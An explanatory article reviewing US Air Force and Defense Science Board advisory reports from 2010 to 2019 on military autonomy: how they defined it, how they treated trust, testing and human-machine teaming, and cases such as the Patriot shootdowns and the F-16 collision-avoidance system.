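# Advice to the US Air Force and the Pentagon on autonomy and trust: the Scientific Advisory Board, the Chief Scientist and the Defense Science Board

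## Who wrote these reports, and what did they mean by autonomy?

The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, the Air Force Chief Scientist and the Defense Science Board have given the United States military much of its scientific advice on autonomous systems. Between 2010 and 2022, all three advised on how far aircraft, vehicles and software should act without a person directing each step. Autonomy here means a system's ability to choose its own actions within set limits, while automation means a machine carrying out steps its designer fixed in advance. The advisers put the boundary between the two in different places, which explains some of their apparent disagreements.

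The Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist published two of the five main reports, *Technology Horizons* (2010) and *Autonomous Horizons* (2015). The Defense Science Board published two more, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) and *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues wrote the fifth, a second volume of *Autonomous Horizons* (2019). The Scientific Advisory Board's own studies followed in 2020 and 2022.

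These reports are primary sources for what the advisers told officials, but their descriptions of the technology are out of date. The Defense Science Board stopped gathering information for its 2016 study in August 2015, and it listed natural language processing among the capabilities "likely available near term". Commercial software has since surpassed much of what was on that list.

### Three advisers without the power to decide

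The Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board dates from 1944. It is a federal advisory committee, a panel of experts that gives the government independent advice under a law on how such panels meet and report. The Secretary of the Air Force gives it study topics each year and receives its advice. The board also reviews the work of the Air Force Research Laboratory in week-long sessions. At an earlier renewal, Inside Defense reported that the board had up to 20 members, who served terms of one to four years.

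The Pentagon renewed the Scientific Advisory Board in 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Renewal of Department of War Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). ("Department of War" is the name the Department of Defense now uses.) In July the board gained 14 new members, with Pamela Evans as chair. The Air Force Secretary nominated them and the Secretary of War approved them, according to Smith (2026), in *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members*. If the old cap of 20 still holds, the new members make up most of the board. The board has stood idle at least once, for 13 months, while the Pentagon reviewed all its advisory committees, as Executive Gov's *Air Forces Scientific Advisory Board Welcomes New Chair in Nilis Sandell* reported.

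The Defense Science Board was also a federal advisory committee, but it served the Secretary of Defense and the whole department. Under its *DSB Charter*, it worked on specific tasks that officials gave it. The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics assigned the tasks for both autonomy reports.

The Defense Science Board no longer exists as a separate body, or soon will not. On 29 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its merger with the Defense Innovation Board, a younger panel. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) presented the merger as a way to fix slow, overlapping committees. The new board takes over the mission of both. A February notice in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Department of War Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), committed the department to terminating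 the two old boards once the new one existed.

The Department of War's *Charter Science, Technology, and Innovation Board* (2026) allows up to 40 members, whom the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must approve. Either official, or the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, sets the board's questions in writing. The charter lapses two years after its filing on 25 February 2026 unless the department renews it. Executive Gov counted 33 members by May. The successor board scheduled a closed meeting that month on the status of a missile test site in the Pacific, rather than on autonomy, according to the Federal Register's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026).

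The Chief Scientist is one person with an office. The holder advises the Air Force Secretary, the Air Force Chief of Staff and the head of the Space Force, according to *Air Force welcomes new chief scientist*, the U.S. Air Force's announcement of Victoria Coleman's swearing-in. Coleman was appointed in April 2021, according to Executive Gov's *Former DARPA Head Victoria Coleman Assumes Air Force Chief Scientist Post* (2021). It is unclear who, if anyone, holds the post at the end of 2026.

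No one is required to follow these advisers' recommendations. Under the new board's charter, the Under Secretary "may act upon" them. The Defense Science Board's 2012 and 2016 reports both carry a notice that their conclusions are not necessarily the department's position. The Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist stated in 2015 that it "does not make decisions regarding official Air Force policy or positions".

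### The reports and the people behind them

| Report | Led by | Task | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist, May 2010 | Werner Dahm | Set out the science and technology the Air Force should pursue to 2030 | Far wider use of autonomy offers the greatest gains, but nobody yet knows how to certify highly adaptive systems |
| Defense Science Board, July 2012 | Robin Murphy and James Shields | Find chances to use autonomy more aggressively, and the obstacles to doing so | The military underuses autonomy that already works, largely through obstacles of its own making |
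| Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist, June 2015 | Mica Endsley | Give direction on autonomy in support of the Air Force's 30-year strategy | Autonomous software should work as a teammate of airmen, who keep authority over warfare |
| Defense Science Board, June 2016 | Ruth David and Paul Nielsen | Identify the scientific, engineering and policy problems that hold back wider use | Autonomy has reached a tipping point in value, so the military must adopt it faster and prepare to counter it |
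| Zacharias and colleagues, March 2019 | Greg Zacharias | Give leaders a vision and researchers a roadmap | Proficient, trusted and flexible systems can turn the Air Force from a service built around aircraft into one built around information |

The Scientific Advisory Board's 2020 and 2022 studies are the last in the series. The Air Force Secretary chose their topics, as is usual for the board.

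For the 2012 report, officials asked the Defense Science Board how to use autonomy more aggressively. When they commissioned the later study in 2014, they asked what stood in the way of greater use. In neither case did they ask whether the military should want more autonomy, so the fact that both reports recommend it is weak evidence that it should. The obstacles the advisers found are more informative. Murphy and Shields blamed poor design, the services' failure to coordinate research, and the rush to send unmanned systems to war before anyone had worked out how to use them or trained the crews.

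Dahm's brief was broader. In a June 2009 memorandum, Air Force Secretary Michael Donley and Chief of Staff Norton Schwartz had asked for a vision of the service's science as a whole. The resulting document also covers satellite navigation, cyber defence and jet engines, but autonomy is its largest theme, in large part because of cost. Dahm named manpower as the biggest cost that research could reduce, and complained that research aimed directly at reducing it had received too little attention.

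Endsley approached the subject differently. Before taking office she had run a company that specialised in situation awareness, the ability to perceive what is happening, understand what it means and project what comes next. Her volume starts from several decades of experience with automation that people struggled to supervise. She planned three volumes, and Zacharias wrote the second with staff from the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Air Force Institute of Technology. It recommended, among other things, a new autonomy team inside the laboratory. That may well have been a good idea, but the laboratory stood to benefit from it.

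David and Nielsen recommended ten demonstration projects and five harder "stretch problems" for researchers. The demonstration projects included mine-hunting by unmanned submarines and software to predict supply needs. David and Nielsen worked under a tight budget and chose not to propose major new programmes.

Several of the same people appear across the three sources. Dahm later chaired the Scientific Advisory Board, and Endsley had served on it before she became Chief Scientist, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Air Force Chief Scientist* noted. Zacharias, Murphy and Shields all sat on the 2016 study, as did Mark Maybury, the Chief Scientist between Dahm and Endsley. A point that recurs in several reports may therefore reflect the shared opinion of one group rather than three independent conclusions. This overlap also makes the disagreements more interesting, including the one over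 the definition of autonomy.

### One aircraft and several definitions

Is an aircraft autonomous if it has no pilot aboard and flies to one waypoint (map position) after another from a list that an operator loaded before take-off?

In 2012 the Defense Science Board's co-chairs, Murphy and Shields, included waypoint navigation in a short list of "existing, proven autonomous capabilities" that the military underused. The others were path planning, automated take-off and landing, and automatic return to base after the aircraft loses communications. Two of the four are called "automated" or "automatic", so Murphy and Shields were evidently not trying to distinguish those words from "autonomous".

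Four years later the same board distinguished sharply between automation and autonomy. For David and Nielsen, autonomy results when someone delegates a decision to an authorised entity, which may then act within specific boundaries. A system governed by prescriptive rules "that permit no deviations" is only automated. To be autonomous, it must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" in pursuit of a goal, using what it knows about the world, itself and the situation. The waypoint aircraft doesn't do this, so it isn't autonomous. It would begin to qualify if it were given only a destination and could work out its own way round a storm.

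Murphy and Shields were in the group that wrote this stricter definition. The Defense Science Board did not always apply it strictly. Its list of commercial applications includes "autonomous vehicles (from autopilot drones to self-driving cars)", though many autopilots only follow a set course. David and Nielsen also conceded that no machine or person is truly autonomous in the strict sense, so they sometimes preferred to write about autonomous *capabilities*, which avoids having to decide whether a whole aircraft is autonomous.

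In the 2015 volume from the Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist, Endsley described autonomy as "well-designed and highly capable automation" and placed it at one end of a spectrum of control. Traditional automation, in her account, needs little or no human involvement but can do only the specific things its designers built it to do. Autonomy uses more sensors and more complex software to cover a wider range of conditions and tasks, including some that nobody fully anticipated. The waypoint aircraft sits low on that spectrum. Endsley used nearly the same case, an operator specifying waypoints for a vehicle to follow, as her example of "fairly low levels of automation".

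Describing autonomy as a spectrum is also awkward, as one of Endsley's examples shows. The F-16 fighter carries a system that detects an imminent crash into the ground, takes control at the last possible moment, pulls the aircraft clear and hands it back to the pilot. Endsley includes systems of this kind in her section on automation, but some pages later she uses the F-16's system as her example of full autonomy. Both descriptions work if full autonomy means only that no person guides or interrupts the machine in one particular function. But then "full" doesn't indicate how much judgement the machine exercises, which is what David and Nielsen cared about.

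The two remaining reports fall on either side of this divide, though neither explicitly settles whether an aircraft that follows fixed waypoints is autonomous. In 2010, Dahm described degrees of autonomy, including relatively low levels that the Air Force could already certify. This is close to Endsley's view, and the waypoint aircraft would probably qualify at the lowest level. In 2019, Zacharias and colleagues called for a system that can change its goal as the situation changes, move between subordinate, peer and supervisory roles, and alter how it carries out a task. Although they presented these abilities as design aims rather than a test of whether a system is autonomous, an aircraft with a fixed list of waypoints has none of them.

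The reports reached different diagnoses partly because they defined autonomy differently, and both can be true of much the same fleet. Murphy and Shields counted waypoint navigation as autonomy and concluded that the military of 2012 already had a good deal of it but underused it. David and Nielsen used a narrower definition and saw a force whose robots and unmanned vehicles were still overwhelmingly under remote control, with slow progress towards anything more.

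It also affects testing. An engineer can test an aircraft that flies a fixed route by checking whether it follows the route. Dahm was worried about machines so adaptable that testers could try only a tiny fraction of the situations they might face. He thought it might take a decade or more to find a way to verify and validate such machines, which means checking that a system meets its specification and that the specification meets the need. Two years later, Murphy and Shields called some autonomous capabilities proven, but they were mostly talking about simpler machines, so their claim doesn't contradict his forecast.

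## What did the reports mean by trust, and how was it to be earned?

The advisers were concerned with different people's trust in machines. Dahm was thinking of the official who has to certify a machine before it enters service, and Murphy and Shields of operators and commanders who doubted that their machines would work. Endsley worried as much about airmen who trust a machine too readily as about those who doubt it. David and Nielsen tried to cover all of these people, along with legislators and the public.

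### Machines that nobody could certify

In the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Technology Horizons* (2010), Dahm called for "certifiable trust in autonomy", which is trust that an authority grants based on evidence. He thought testers could not get this evidence for highly adaptive machines because they could try so few of the possible situations.

Suppose a piece of software reads 20 inputs, each of which can take ten values. That makes 10²⁰ combinations, and a test rig running a million trials a second would need about three million years to try them all. Any untried combination may hide a design error. Since verification and validation (V&V) could not find those errors, Dahm concluded that nobody could certify such machines for anything beyond "comparatively trivial applications".

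Dahm wrote that engineers could already design systems with "immense levels of autonomy", and this was part of the problem. If such systems are easy to build but hard to certify, a rival that skips certification gets them into service first. Dahm said only that such a rival could gain an advantage, and his caution was sensible, because the rival's fleet might contain serious errors that verification and validation (V&V) would have caught.

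One of the four "grand challenges" that Dahm set for Air Force researchers was to build software that could take over some or all of the work of battle management, deployment planning and logistics. They would then run it in a large mock-up of an air operations centre, using recorded or realistic data, to see how it coped with exceptional events and corrupted information. They would also compare its decisions with those of human operators and measure how far people's trust in it matched the results. The target date was 2017.

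Alongside the software, researchers were to develop general V&V methods that estimate confidence statistically, without testing everything. For example, if a system passes 3,000 randomly chosen trials without a failure, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials. But this holds only if the trials resemble the situations the system will face, and an enemy will look for situations that the testers left out.

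In their foreword to a 2011 reprint from the Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist, the Air Force's leaders promised to pursue the grand challenges. Progress on verification and validation was slow, closer to Dahm's forecast of a decade or more than to his target date. In 2015 Endsley still judged the available techniques "generally insufficient" for systems that learn, and in 2016 David and Nielsen called the Pentagon's methods for testing such software inadequate.

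### Operators with reasons to doubt

Certification had hardly delayed the unmanned systems that Murphy and Shields studied, because the military had sent these systems to war without it. When the Defense Science Board reported in 2012, no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before it reached the field. Troops often learned to use the systems in combat. The Air Force took ten months to train a crew member for the Predator drone and the Army took three months, and neither had a high-fidelity simulator for pilots and sensor operators. Units added staff to work around the systems' limitations.

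Murphy and Shields found that commanders and operators doubted whether autonomous functions would work as intended in every situation. They attributed some of this doubt to the word "autonomy", which made some military leaders picture computers taking uncontrolled action. But commanders and operators also had good reasons for doubt, since they complained of poorly designed equipment that was rushed into use untested, with few spare parts and little training.

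Murphy and Shields recommended better tests and interfaces that show the basis of a machine's decisions, but they also wanted training techniques "that explicitly build trust in autonomous systems". Whether such training is useful or dangerous depends on whether the machine deserves the trust. They also had a financial motive, since the services could remove the people who back up automated functions only once operators trusted those functions. They did, however, ask researchers to find ways to measure trust.

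They suggested starting the training early, with a person secretly or openly standing in for the unfinished machine, so that crews could work out how they wanted to use it. However, the person may show better judgement than the eventual software, which could lead crews to expect too much of it in service.

Their most telling example is the test range, which for safety confined an unmanned system to a scripted path. If the system departed from the script, the staff often aborted the test, and in many cases the range's termination equipment damaged or destroyed the vehicle. This practice suits a machine on a fixed route, but not one whose purpose is to find a better route when conditions change. Murphy and Shields wanted testers to ask whether the system achieved the mission's goals, and to predict its behaviour with a stated degree of uncertainty. Their model was IBM's Watson, the computer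 that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and gave a confidence level with each answer.

### Trust that matches performance

Endsley's 2015 volume for the Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist changed the aim from increasing trust to making it accurate. An airman should know when to rely on a system, how far, and when to step in. This is calibrated trust, which Endsley also called "informed trust". Too much trust leads to complacency, and too little leads people to resist or abandon a system that would have helped them.

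A system's overall reliability is a poor guide to how much an operator should trust it on a given day. A target-recognition system might be right 99 per cent of the time in clear weather and 60 per cent in fog. If nine days in ten are clear and the other is foggy, its average is about 95 per cent. An operator who is 95 per cent confident in it every day would trust it slightly too little in clear weather and far too much in fog.

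Endsley gave several reasons why people get this wrong. Some lie in the system: how reliable it is, how reliable it seems, how quickly it responds, whether people can understand and predict it, and whether it has failed recently. People lose trust quickly after a failure and regain it slowly, so one conspicuous fault can make a crew distrust a machine that is usually right. Other reasons lie in the individual, such as a general willingness to trust and confidence in doing the job unaided. Time pressure, heavy workload and competing tasks also affect how far someone relies on a machine, even though none of them makes it more accurate.

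Much of Endsley's design advice follows from this. The system should explain its reasoning briefly, monitor its own health and check whether conditions still fit the assumptions behind its design. Airmen should train with it both within and outside its normal limits, so that they learn to recognise signs of trouble. She also warned against lifelike faces and glib conversation, because they encourage people to overestimate what a machine can do. That warning remains relevant now that fluent conversation is an ordinary feature of commercial software.

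Some of these aims conflict with performance. A system built on simple logical rules can show how it reached its conclusions, but it tends to be slow and to fail in situations its designers didn't foresee. A deep neural network may be fast and adaptable but offer little explanation of its conclusions. Endsley left the trade-off to designers but wanted them to make it deliberately.

In 2019, in the second volume from the Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist, Zacharias and his colleagues added a definition of trust from organisational research. Mayer and colleagues had defined it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the action of another party", whether or not the first party can monitor or control the second. A commander who can constantly watch a machine and overrule it needs to trust it less than one who loses contact with it for six hours.

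Zacharias and his colleagues also considered the stakes. The expected loss from a machine is roughly the chance that it fails multiplied by the damage a failure would do. An autonomous forklift in a warehouse rarely fails, and when it does it may drop a pallet. A military system works in confused conditions against people trying to defeat it, and its mistakes can kill, so both the chance of failure and the damage are higher. A record of reliability that justifies trust in a warehouse might therefore not justify it in combat.

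The 2019 volume lists six qualities that increase people's trust in a system when it appears to have them: competence, dependability, integrity (the system is neither broken nor compromised), predictability, timeliness and a tendency to reduce uncertainty. A polished system with a hidden fault can appear to have all six, so Zacharias and his colleagues compared trust with reliability as separate quantities and treated high trust in an unreliable system as a mistake. They also cited research suggesting that a person's gaze can sometimes reveal trust, for instance through how often the person checks on the automation. That would help with the measurement Murphy and Shields had asked for.

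The Chief Scientist's office wrote much more about how people should trust machines than about verification and validation (V&V), or how testers should establish that the machines are trustworthy. Endsley had planned to cover V&V in a third volume, together with cyber security and communications, but that volume seems never to have appeared. The 2019 book has a four-page appendix on test and evaluation.

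### Trustworthiness before and after deployment

David and Nielsen tried to connect the two problems in the Defense Science Board's 2016 study. They asked designers to make a system trustworthy for its intended missions, meaning competent, reliable and sound, and to give people a straightforward way to tell, once it is operating, whether it is still working reliably and within its limits. Even a well-designed system needs that check, because conditions vary and an enemy may change them on purpose.

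David and Nielsen identified six barriers to trust, which Zacharias and his colleagues later took up.

| Barrier | How it causes trouble |
|---|---|
| The machine senses and reasons unlike a person | Different sensors give it a different picture of events, and its algorithms may reach a conclusion by a route no human would take |
| It lacks awareness of itself or its surroundings | It may not notice ice on a wing, false satellite-navigation signals or conditions outside its design |
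| People cannot easily observe, predict, direct or audit it | Its teammates cannot see what it is doing, foresee its next move, stop it in time or reconstruct its reasoning afterwards |
| People and machine do not understand each other's goals | In some airliner accidents of the 1990s, the crew was trying to land while the flight computer was trying to abort the landing |
| The interface is poor | Pointing and clicking with a mouse can be too slow in an emergency |
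| The system learns | Its abilities and limits change after testers have approved it |

Systems that learn are the hardest to certify. Testing shows how the software behaved with the settings it had at the time. Learning changes those settings, so the same input can later produce a different response. The old results are evidence about the new version only to the extent that the changes are small and well understood. David and Nielsen wrote that learning systems "will outgrow their initial verification and validation".

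The behavior of a system that learns also depends on the order of events it has experienced. Two identical aircraft that learn on different missions may behave differently afterward, so testers would have to consider possible histories as well as possible inputs. An enemy could also stage misleading situations so that the system learns the wrong behavior.

David and Nielsen allowed for stopping the learning before deployment. Endsley had already pointed out that a frozen system cannot adapt to a changing world, so it may become as brittle as the older automation. David and Nielsen also proposed giving human teammates a record of the machine's training and experience, much as an officer learns about a new arrival from a service record. The idea is appealing, but a machine's record would be harder to interpret. Officers can infer a good deal from a colleague's record because they know roughly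 how people learn, and they have much less basis for guessing what a machine has learned from the same experience.

The main proposal was to keep testing throughout a system's life. Developers would begin with experiments and early ideas about how to use the system, then design, test, train, operate and maintain it, and feed what they learned into the next version. Simulation and red teaming, in which an independent group looks for weaknesses from the enemy's point of view, would continue at every stage.

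David and Nielsen recommended running thousands of random but realistic cases in simulation and measuring performance statistically. Testers would then try selected extreme cases in the real world to check that the machine behaved as the simulation had predicted. A mismatch would cast doubt on the simulated results. They found that some Pentagon programmes were poorly prepared to do this because staff did not update their models as the design changed.

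David and Nielsen took their example from commercial software companies, which release a basic version early, add functions in small steps and return to an earlier version if an update goes wrong. They thought logistics would be a good place to try this, since experts can quickly judge a supply plan against known stocks and orders. They argued that the Pentagon slowed this approach by strictly separating developmental testing, done while a system is being built, from operational testing, done under realistic conditions before it enters service. They may have been right about the delay, but the separation also gives the military a second opinion from people who did not build the system, and without it red teams would have to supply some of that independence.

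David and Nielsen also wanted developers to be able to upgrade parts of a system without repeating all the earlier tests. This saves much time if the parts interact only in expected ways. Yet they warned elsewhere that groups of autonomous machines can produce collective behaviour that is hard to foresee, so developers would need strong evidence before skipping any tests.

### The Patriot shootings

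During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified both aircraft as incoming missiles. In the Defense Science Board's 2012 report, Murphy and Shields mentioned friendly-fire deaths as an example of the new ways more autonomous systems can fail. They cited a study by John Hawley and Anna Mares of the lessons from Patriot, but did not discuss the case further.

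In a 2005 study of the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board had found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. This made sense against a heavy missile attack, when people would have little time to decide. But in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and a great many friendly aircraft, and the equipment for identifying them as friendly performed very poorly.

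Dahm's argument explains only part of this. The Patriot was an established weapon following fixed rules, not a highly adaptive machine that no known method of V&V could handle. More realistic testing might have exposed the danger, and it would not have required new mathematics. Operators' doubt, the problem Murphy and Shields emphasised, explains even less, since more doubt might have saved lives. Their complaints about design and training fit much better.

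The idea of calibrated trust best explains the crews' part in the failure. They relied on the system in a situation where it deserved less reliance. Invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose a system correctly recognises every missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. If 20 missiles and 20 friendly flights approach, nearly every alarm is real. With 20 missiles and 20,000 friendly flights, about half the alarms are false. The system's error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, a crew that trusts every alarm will fire on friendly flights about as often as on missiles.

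That explanation alone would be unfair, since the Army had taught the crews to trust the software and they had very little time to question it. Telling people to calibrate their trust does little good if they cannot see why the machine reached its conclusion. As David and Nielsen's second requirement suggests, the crews needed a quick way to recognise when the system was working outside the conditions that justified its automatic mode, and enough control to act on that knowledge. The 2005 study accordingly recommended more operator involvement, with changes to the software, displays and training.

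### What testing policy now requires

Official policy has adopted part of this advice. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012, requires extensive verification and validation and realistic testing before a weapon enters service. The Defense Science Board noted in 2016 that the directive also recommends automated tools for repeating software tests after a change, although covering every path through a learning system is difficult. A revision in January 2023 added a requirement to test a weapon again if machine learning changes how it operates. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

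Under these rules, a single certification isn't enough for the whole life of a system that learns. But the rules don't supply the general method that Dahm wanted. They specify when officials must retest a weapon, but not how much evidence is enough for a machine that could face more situations than anyone can test.

Retesting also requires staff. In 2016 David and Nielsen asked the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees the services' operational testing, to help establish a new approach to testing software that learns. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff.

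## How did the reports divide work between people and machines?

In 2012 the Defense Science Board told the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy, which are scales running from full human control of a task to full machine control. Three years later, Endsley based her design for the Air Force on such a scale. The reports disagreed most sharply on this point, although they agreed on more than the conflict suggests.

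### The case against levels

The best-known scale dates from the 1970s, when the engineer Thomas Sheridan and a colleague described ten levels at which a person and a computer could share a decision. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time, and at level 10 it acts without consulting anyone.

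According to Murphy and Shields, Sheridan only wanted terms to describe what the person and the computer are doing at a given moment. They blamed planners, not Sheridan, for turning his levels into a roadmap, with each level a harder milestone than the last. A programme could then reach its next milestone by adding a sophisticated function, whether or not it helped the crew do its job.

A single level of autonomy also describes a mission poorly, because autonomy can differ between tasks and change over time. A drone might steer itself while one person searches its video and another decides whether to fire, and this division of work may change again when it lands.

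Murphy and Shields thought the roadmaps caused practical problems. Engineers concentrated on the computer and neglected the displays that show operators what it is doing. When the machine couldn't handle something, the services assigned more people. The roadmaps also added to commanders' fears, because they implied that the military was working towards machines nobody supervised. Murphy and Shields answered that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. They based these claims on earlier research and on what they had seen of military programmes, and did not compare programmes that used levels with programmes that didn't.

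### Three views and five trade-offs

Murphy and Shields proposed that designers examine a system from three views instead of using levels of autonomy. The first view covers who performs each mental task, from the operator of one vehicle, through the leader of a team, to the commander of a whole mission. Most autonomy in 2012 helped the operator. Commanders still matched dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, although planning software is well suited to that job.

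The second view covers how the division of work shifts during a mission. Before take-off, software can plan routes while people set limits on what the machine may do. In flight, the software can check for changes that make the plan obsolete. At the end of the mission, it can sort the data and land the aircraft.

The third view covers what designers give up when they add autonomy. Murphy and Shields listed five trade-offs.

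| Trade-off | What designers must balance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best performance in expected situations against the ability to cope with surprises | The system becomes brittle, working well only in the situations its designers foresaw |
| Plans | Following a plan efficiently against checking thoroughly that it still fits | The system persists with a plan that events have overtaken |
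| Impact | Concentrating decisions and action in one unit against spreading them across several | Coordination takes too much effort and too many people |
| Perspectives | Local detail against a view of the whole battlefield | People receive too much data and decide more slowly |
| Responsibility | Short-term goals against long-term goals | People and machines stop working well together |

These categories are hard to keep apart. One list in the 2012 report even has the descriptions of "impact" and "perspectives" swapped.

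Drones such as the Predator needed many people to support them. The military had expected to keep 20 drone patrols in the air, but demand rose to 85, flying day and night. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support one patrol, and at that rate 85 patrols would need more than 14,000. The Predator also collected so much data that the military needed 30 per cent more analysts, yet only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot. Murphy and Shields said the services could reduce 30 per cent of the Predator's operating costs by letting the aircraft take off and land by itself.

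Some of these figures are weak evidence about design, because more patrols need more people however well engineers divide the work. The take-off and landing example is stronger evidence, because people were doing an expensive job that proven software could do. Small drones carried by soldiers also often needed one person to fly and another to watch the video, when existing software could have let one part-time operator manage several drones.

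The framework gives designers questions to ask but no limit on acceptable brittleness. Murphy and Shields acknowledged that setting one would require a formal measure of brittleness.

The Defense Science Board's research priorities had a clearer effect. The Board wanted the services to coordinate work on human-machine collaboration, perception, large teams of crewed and uncrewed systems, and testing. The Pentagon's Autonomy Community of Interest, a group that coordinates the services' research, organised its work under four very similar headings. The Board was not solely responsible for this, since the Pentagon had already made autonomy a research priority in 2011.

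### Flexible autonomy

In her 2015 volume for the Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist, Endsley proposed flexible autonomy, in which each function would have its own level of autonomy and that level could change. Control of a function, or of a whole vehicle, would pass back and forth between the airman and the machine.

Endsley divided a function into gathering and combining information, generating options, choosing between them and carrying out the choice. Her scale depends on how much of this the machine does:

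- **Fully manual:** the airman does all of it.
- **Implementation aiding:** the machine carries out the airman's decision, as a guided weapon does.
- **Situation awareness support:** the machine combines data into a picture of events.
- **Decision aiding:** the machine lists and ranks options.
- **Supervisory control:** the machine runs the whole function, but the airman sets its goals and can step in.
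- **Full autonomy:** the machine runs the function without guidance or interruption.

The airman would usually choose the machine's level of autonomy. A high level makes more sense when the airman can check the machine's work as it happens and a mistake would do little harm. The machine should take over without being asked only in special cases, such as when the airman is unconscious or a missile is seconds away.

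Endsley wanted airmen to stay involved because of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have only been monitoring a machine are slow to notice a fault and then slow to work out what is wrong. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second travels two and a half kilometres during a ten-second delay. Endsley gave three causes: displays that show too little information, the difficulty of staying alert (attention can fade after 30 minutes) and the loss of understanding when people watch a task instead of doing it. Automation can also leave people idle in the quiet parts of a flight and overload them during take-off and landing.

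The kind of help matters too. Endsley cited experiments in which people stayed more aware of the situation when a machine gathered information or carried out tasks than when it generated options or chose between them. Automated decision-making also tended to increase workload and generally helped only when people were not busy. The difference was greatest when the machine was unreliable.

People combine a machine's recommendation with their own judgement rather than simply checking one against the other, so bad advice can pull them towards a mistake, and weighing the advice takes time. Endsley therefore preferred software that criticises a plan after the person has made it. Software that helps with information can also mislead, and she warned against directing an airman's attention to part of a scene unless the software is highly reliable.

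For control to pass smoothly between a person and a machine, they need shared situation awareness, meaning the same understanding of the parts of the situation that affect both their jobs. They can have the same raw data and still disagree about what it means and what will happen next. For example, a drone and its operator might both detect a stopped lorry. The drone's software classifies it as broken down and plans to fly on, while the operator suspects an ambush and expects the drone to circle. Endsley wanted people and machines to exchange these interpretations and forecasts, and to keep track of each other's goals, decisions and tasks.

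This would be difficult to build. Six possible levels for each of five functions make 7,776 combinations, and Endsley herself advised against giving a system many modes because pilots lose track of which one is active. In the 2016 study, David and Nielsen wanted the division of work to evolve as the technology improved, but warned that a system capable of both full human control and complete autonomy could be costly to build.

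### The F-16 that saves its pilot

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Endsley's example of full autonomy, shows why a level of autonomy should apply to a single function. The pilot may be flying by hand and choosing targets with help from the radar. Meanwhile, the collision system independently monitors the ground, calculates possible escape paths and takes over only to prevent a crash.

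Requiring the pilot's approval would defeat the purpose of the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system. An F-16 descending at 200 metres a second from 1,000 metres hits the ground in five seconds, and its pilot may be unconscious. In 2016 the system saved a student pilot who had blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, later credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

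The system largely avoids the out-of-the-loop problem because it takes over when the pilot is failing, instead of relying on the pilot to take over when it fails. It acts at the last possible moment, so it rarely interferes with deliberate low flying. It also needs little shared situation awareness, since pilots almost always want to avoid hitting the ground. Few military decisions are this simple. For example, software that has to decide whether an unknown aircraft is hostile has a less clear goal and a less obvious remedy.

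Even this case doesn't quite fit Endsley's scale, because she defined full autonomy as leaving people no ability to intervene, and the F-16's pilot can override the system. The override does follow her design advice, since she also recommended one for machines that act on their own.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

Murphy and Shields would have little reason to object to the F-16 case, because they too thought that a machine could control one function while a person controlled another, and that the division should change during a mission. Both sides rejected a single fixed level of autonomy for a whole vehicle, so much of their disagreement is about wording.

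The reports did disagree on some points. Murphy and Shields wanted the military to use waypoint navigation more, but Endsley advised against software that queues up several waypoints in advance, because it leaves the airman less involved than choosing each step would. She also expected systems to become more autonomous gradually, a progression similar to the roadmaps that Murphy and Shields opposed.

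They also disagreed about whether levels are useful to designers, and specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, still argue about it. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. The harm was greatest when machines chose actions rather than only analysing information, as Endsley's account would predict.

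In a 2018 exchange in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning argued that levels of automation had given designers of real systems little help and that researchers should consider dropping them. Endsley replied that the level of automation remains an important design choice, though only one of several. Two years later, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that the expected trade-off did not appear in an experiment with licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator.

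Trained crews with procedures and colleagues may cope better than volunteers doing a simplified task. If so, levels are useful for identifying where problems may arise but a poor guide to how a particular crew will perform, so the Air Force would still have to test its own crews.

### How much autonomy did they want?

Dahm made the boldest claims about machines. *Technology Horizons*, from the Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist, stated that by 2030 people would be "the weakest component in a wide array of systems and processes". It also described itself as "neither a prediction of the future nor a forecast", which is hard to reconcile with that claim. In a speech that August, Dahm said more bluntly that people were still more capable than machines, but "by 2030 that is absolutely not going to ..." (Mayer, 2010, *Chief Scientist describes future technology*).

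Four years before Dahm's date, his forecast looks accurate for much of the work people do on computers, but less so as a claim about every human ability. The strongest AI systems can match or beat skilled people at many tasks in programming, mathematics and data analysis. Dahm also expected people and machines to become so closely coupled that it would be hard to tell where one ended and the other began. He suggested drugs, implants and genetic modification as ways to improve human performance. Progress in these areas has been much slower, and people mostly work with software through screens and keyboards.

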